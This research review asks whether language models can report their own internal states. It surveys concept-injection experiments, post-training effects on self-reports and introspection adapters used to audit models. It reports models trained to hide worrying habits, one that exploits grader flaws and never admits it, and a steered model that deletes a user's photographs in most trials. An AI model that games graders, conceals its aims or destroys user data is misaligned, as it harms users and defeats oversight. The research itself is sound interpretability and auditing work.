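People's explanations of their own behaviour are not a very high standard for judging a language model's reports about itself. In a 1977 review, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and when asked, nearly all denied that position had affected their choice. In other experiments, people's explanations of their own behaviour were similar to those of outsiders who had only heard about the situation. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on common beliefs about why people act as they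 do.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, and secretly handed them the other one. People noticed the switch in at most about a quarter of the trials. Many then explained their choice by describing the face they had rejected. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) cites work by Koriat showing that, similarly, people's sense of how well they had memorized something could come from mere familiarity.

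But Nisbett and Wilson criticized only people's reports about the causes of their behaviour, and accepted that people know a good deal about what they are currently feeling or thinking. A model therefore does worse than a person if it can't report its current state, but not if it can't explain its behaviour.

### Injecting a thought

To check a self-report, researchers need to know what is happening inside the model. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, solved this by adding a known pattern to a model's activity. To find the pattern for a word such as "bread", he recorded the model's activity when it was asked about bread and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, added the pattern, and asked whether it noticed anything.

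A trial counted as a success if the model said it had noticed a thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, Anthropic's most capable models at the time, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, the released Claude models never claimed to detect one. The model couldn't have inferred the answer from its own words, because it hadn't yet written anything about the concept. However, Lindsey warns that other details in a report, such as a description of the thought as "overly intense", may be invented.

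In another experiment, he forced the model to answer "bread" to an unrelated sentence, then asked whether it had meant to. Normally it said the word was an accident. When he added the pattern for "bread" to its activity before the forced word, it more often said it had meant the word and made up a reason. This resembles the experiment with the swapped photographs, but here the false claim depended on the model's earlier internal activity.

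An injection might also push a model toward saying yes. Lindsey found no such effect on unrelated questions, but it can occur in small models. In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026) asked steered models questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Stronger injections increased the bias toward yes without making the models better at detecting an injection.

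### What post-training does to the answers

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied its effect on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They suspected that learning to refuse requests had also taught the model to deny having thoughts, so they removed the direction in its activity that produces refusals.

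At an injection strength of 2, this raised the detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. The share of injections that the model both detected and named correctly rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

These rates determine how much an answer is worth. If researchers inject a thought in half of all trials, the chance that a particular trial contained one is as follows:

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Says yes with an injection | Says yes without one | Chance of an injection after "yes" | Chance after "no" |
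|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | about 40% | 42.3% | about 49% | about 51% |
| After post-training | 10.8% | 0% | close to 100% | 47% |
| With refusals removed | 63.8% | 7.3% | 90% | 28% |

Before post-training, a language model's answers about its internals are useless as evidence. After it, a "yes" is very strong evidence, but a "no" hardly changes the odds. Someone who took the model's denials as seriously as a person's would therefore be misled, as orthonormal predicted.

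Macar and colleagues then trained a single bias vector, a fixed pattern added to one layer regardless of the input, on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. The detection rate rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the rate of both detecting and naming the concept rose by 54.7 points, with no false positives. The improvement also appeared when they injected the concept at layers after the bias vector's layer. They conclude that the vector mostly makes the model more likely to report what it already detects.

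The researchers traced the denials to features they call gates, which promote the answer "no". An injected pattern activates many other features that each weakly suppress the gates, and the model says "yes" if their combined suppression is strong enough. When the researchers returned the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate dropped from 39.5% to 10.1%. The gates were much less responsive in the model before post-training.

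Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely, was the stage that raised correct detections above false positives. In OLMo 3.1 32B, another open model, false positives exceeded correct detections by 11.5 points before DPO, and correct detections were 9.8 points ahead afterwards. In the researchers' own training runs, correct detections were 14.4 points ahead after DPO, but only 0.6 points ahead when the researchers shuffled which answers counted as preferred. The answer pairs did not have to cover any particular subject.

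This fits orthonormal's claim that training toward good responses shapes what a model says about itself. It also partly supports Thane's view, since training that didn't require examples of introspection made a "yes" answer more reliable.

### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Models often detect an injected concept without correctly identifying it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6% to 53.9% of injections and correctly named the concept in 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama detected 4.3% to 31.7% and named the concept in 0.7% to 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama).

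When Qwen named the wrong concept, it guessed "apple" 74.8% of the time. Its wrong guesses were mostly common, pleasant and concrete things, but they should have resembled the injected concept if the model had partial access to the content. Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may detect that something is unusual and then invent an explanation.

The control questions make the detection less impressive. At one of the better settings, Qwen also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and it said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. These rates were lower than for the real question, so Qwen probably did detect some injections. At many other layers, though, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

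Singh and colleagues think models may be detecting irregularities of any kind. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but left its activity alone. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often reported this as an injected thought. Even when the researchers offered "the text was manipulated" as an answer, the models couldn't reliably tell this condition from a real injection. A simple rule could make a model report an injection whenever its activity was unusually strong, without the model representing anything about its own internals.

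Reporting where a change occurred is harder than reporting that one occurred. In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked three small open models to identify the position. The models were right 44% to 66% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, though the researchers had selected concepts that the models located well. A few attention heads carried the location, while a separate group affected whether the model reported a change at all. Restoring the second group's normal activity suppressed the report even when the first group still carried the location.

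But the location of an injected pattern may be easy to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a strong pattern into one of nine sentences and trained a simple classifier to identify the sentence from the model's later activity. When the model had random weights, the classifier was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.1% for guessing. After the model had a little training, the classifier reached 98.3%, while the model's own answers were still at chance. By the end of pretraining, before any post-training, the model's answers were right 89.6% of the time. This may not conflict with Macar and colleagues' results, because the question assumed that a sentence had changed, so the model didn't have to decide whether to say no.

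### States that affect behaviour but not reports

In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Emilio Ferrara altered the internal activity of eight open models with up to 15 billion weights and asked them whether anything had changed. Their answers told real changes from sham ones no better than guessing. A simple classifier given the same activity told them apart with 75% to 95.8% accuracy in the two models where he had calibrated the strength of the changes. One model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence tended to be lower after a real change.

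His November follow-up, *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026), used a pattern that other researchers had identified with pain. He added it to models while they did neutral tasks, then asked them what had changed. To rule out clues in the wording, he asked the same question of an unaltered copy that saw only the altered model's text. Across pain, sadness and fear, there were 2 trials out of 12,960 paired trials in which a model with 7 or 8 billion weights named the emotion and the copy didn't. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, never named pain in 2,880 trials.

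The pattern still had a large effect on behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B could either delete a user's photographs or turn on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials with the pain pattern and in 16% to 29% with the sadness pattern. With a small trained add-on, the 7- and 8-billion-weight models correctly reported the injected state on every task held out from training.

"Pain" may be the wrong name for this state, which would explain some of the failures. When Ferrara had models complete the phrase "I feel" while the pattern was active, they wrote words such as "guilty" and "ashamed" but never a word for physical pain. However, the models rarely reported that anything had changed, whereas a person in a state strong enough to change their behaviour this much would usually notice something.

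*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026) found a similar gap without altering any internal activity. Researchers changed a word in a model's answer while it was still writing. All 19 models assigned lower probability to the text that followed, but almost none reported tampering. Those that mentioned something odd attributed it to a typo, a joke or a mistake in the user's question, much as people invented reasons for choosing a face they hadn't picked.

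Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5 is unusually skeptical of its self-reports and repeatedly asks people to check them against evidence from its internals. This is good advice, although training shaped that skepticism too.

### Reporting habits learned in training

Unlike an artificially injected thought, a habit learned in training is part of how the model normally works. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained many copies of a model to have known habits, such as playing down fire risks. They then trained one small add-on, the adapter, that made each copy describe its own habit when asked. They wanted the adapter to work on models with habits that were not in its training data.

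The adapter was tested on AuditBench, an existing set of 56 models trained to have worrying habits and not to disclose them. With the adapter, 50 of them described their habit correctly at least some of the time. An automated investigator that could use the adapter identified the habit in 59% of attempts on average, compared with 53% for the next-best method. The investigator could make ten guesses per attempt.

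The main weakness is false confessions. When the researchers applied the adapter to a model without a special habit, the model often described habits from the adapter's training. The adapter also led some models to report deliberately underperforming when they hadn't. A confession can therefore guide further investigation, but it doesn't prove that the model behaves as described.

Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter mostly brings out knowledge already in the model, because even a single added vector works reasonably well. A vector is too simple to contain descriptions of many different habits, so the model must supply them. Larger models also did better. In one family, accuracy in describing unfamiliar habits rose from 37.7% with 0.6 billion weights to 77.3% with 14 billion, while models without the adapter stayed below 10%.

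### Does an unused ability count as slack?

That a single vector can release so much unused ability suggests training doesn't remove everything that doesn't contribute to the final response. Lederman and Mahowald found further signs of this unused ability in trials where the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the odds of "yes" against "no" were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but later layers suppressed them.

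This is hard to reconcile with orthonormal's picture of patterns in a "knife fight in a phone booth", but it doesn't contradict Millidge's narrower argument. Ordinary training contains no injected thoughts, so the ability to report them has no direct effect on the loss and is at most neutral slack. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that the same circuits might help the model notice typos or abrupt changes of subject, in which case the ability may not be slack at all.

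Ferrara's successful classifiers are weaker evidence of an unused ability than the bias vector and the adapter. Rubin and colleagues could read the location of an injection from random networks, so information can be present before training has built anything that uses it. The bias vector and the adapter show that a small change can connect the information to the model's words.

None of these experiments compared learning rules. If raters reward a model for denying that it has thoughts, equilibrium propagation would push it toward the same denials as backpropagation, since both follow nearly the same gradient. Orthonormal's advice not to read a model's self-reports the way we would read a person's could therefore be right even if the explanation based on slack is wrong.

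### Self-descriptions that become true

Some experimental evidence supports Thane's suggestion that a self-description can become true. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal patterns that make a model likely to say a particular word later. A small set of these patterns also takes part in the model's silent reasoning, but the model can't report most of its processing, which lies outside the set. After post-training, patterns for an assistant's reactions, such as concern, appeared while the model was still reading a user's message.

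If a model reasons with things it might say, training what it would say should change how it acts. Researchers trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour then improved in conversations without interruptions, although they hadn't trained that behaviour directly. Internal patterns for words such as "honest" became active, and removing them mostly reversed the improvement. Training a model's reports can therefore change the internal states behind them.

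But orthonormal had replied that being one way and reporting another can sometimes be advantageous, and Shenoy and colleagues tested a model like that. Its earlier training had taught it to exploit flaws in automated graders and to hide this aim. The adapter led the model to report 16 of its 52 habits, but it never reported that it was trying to get a high score.
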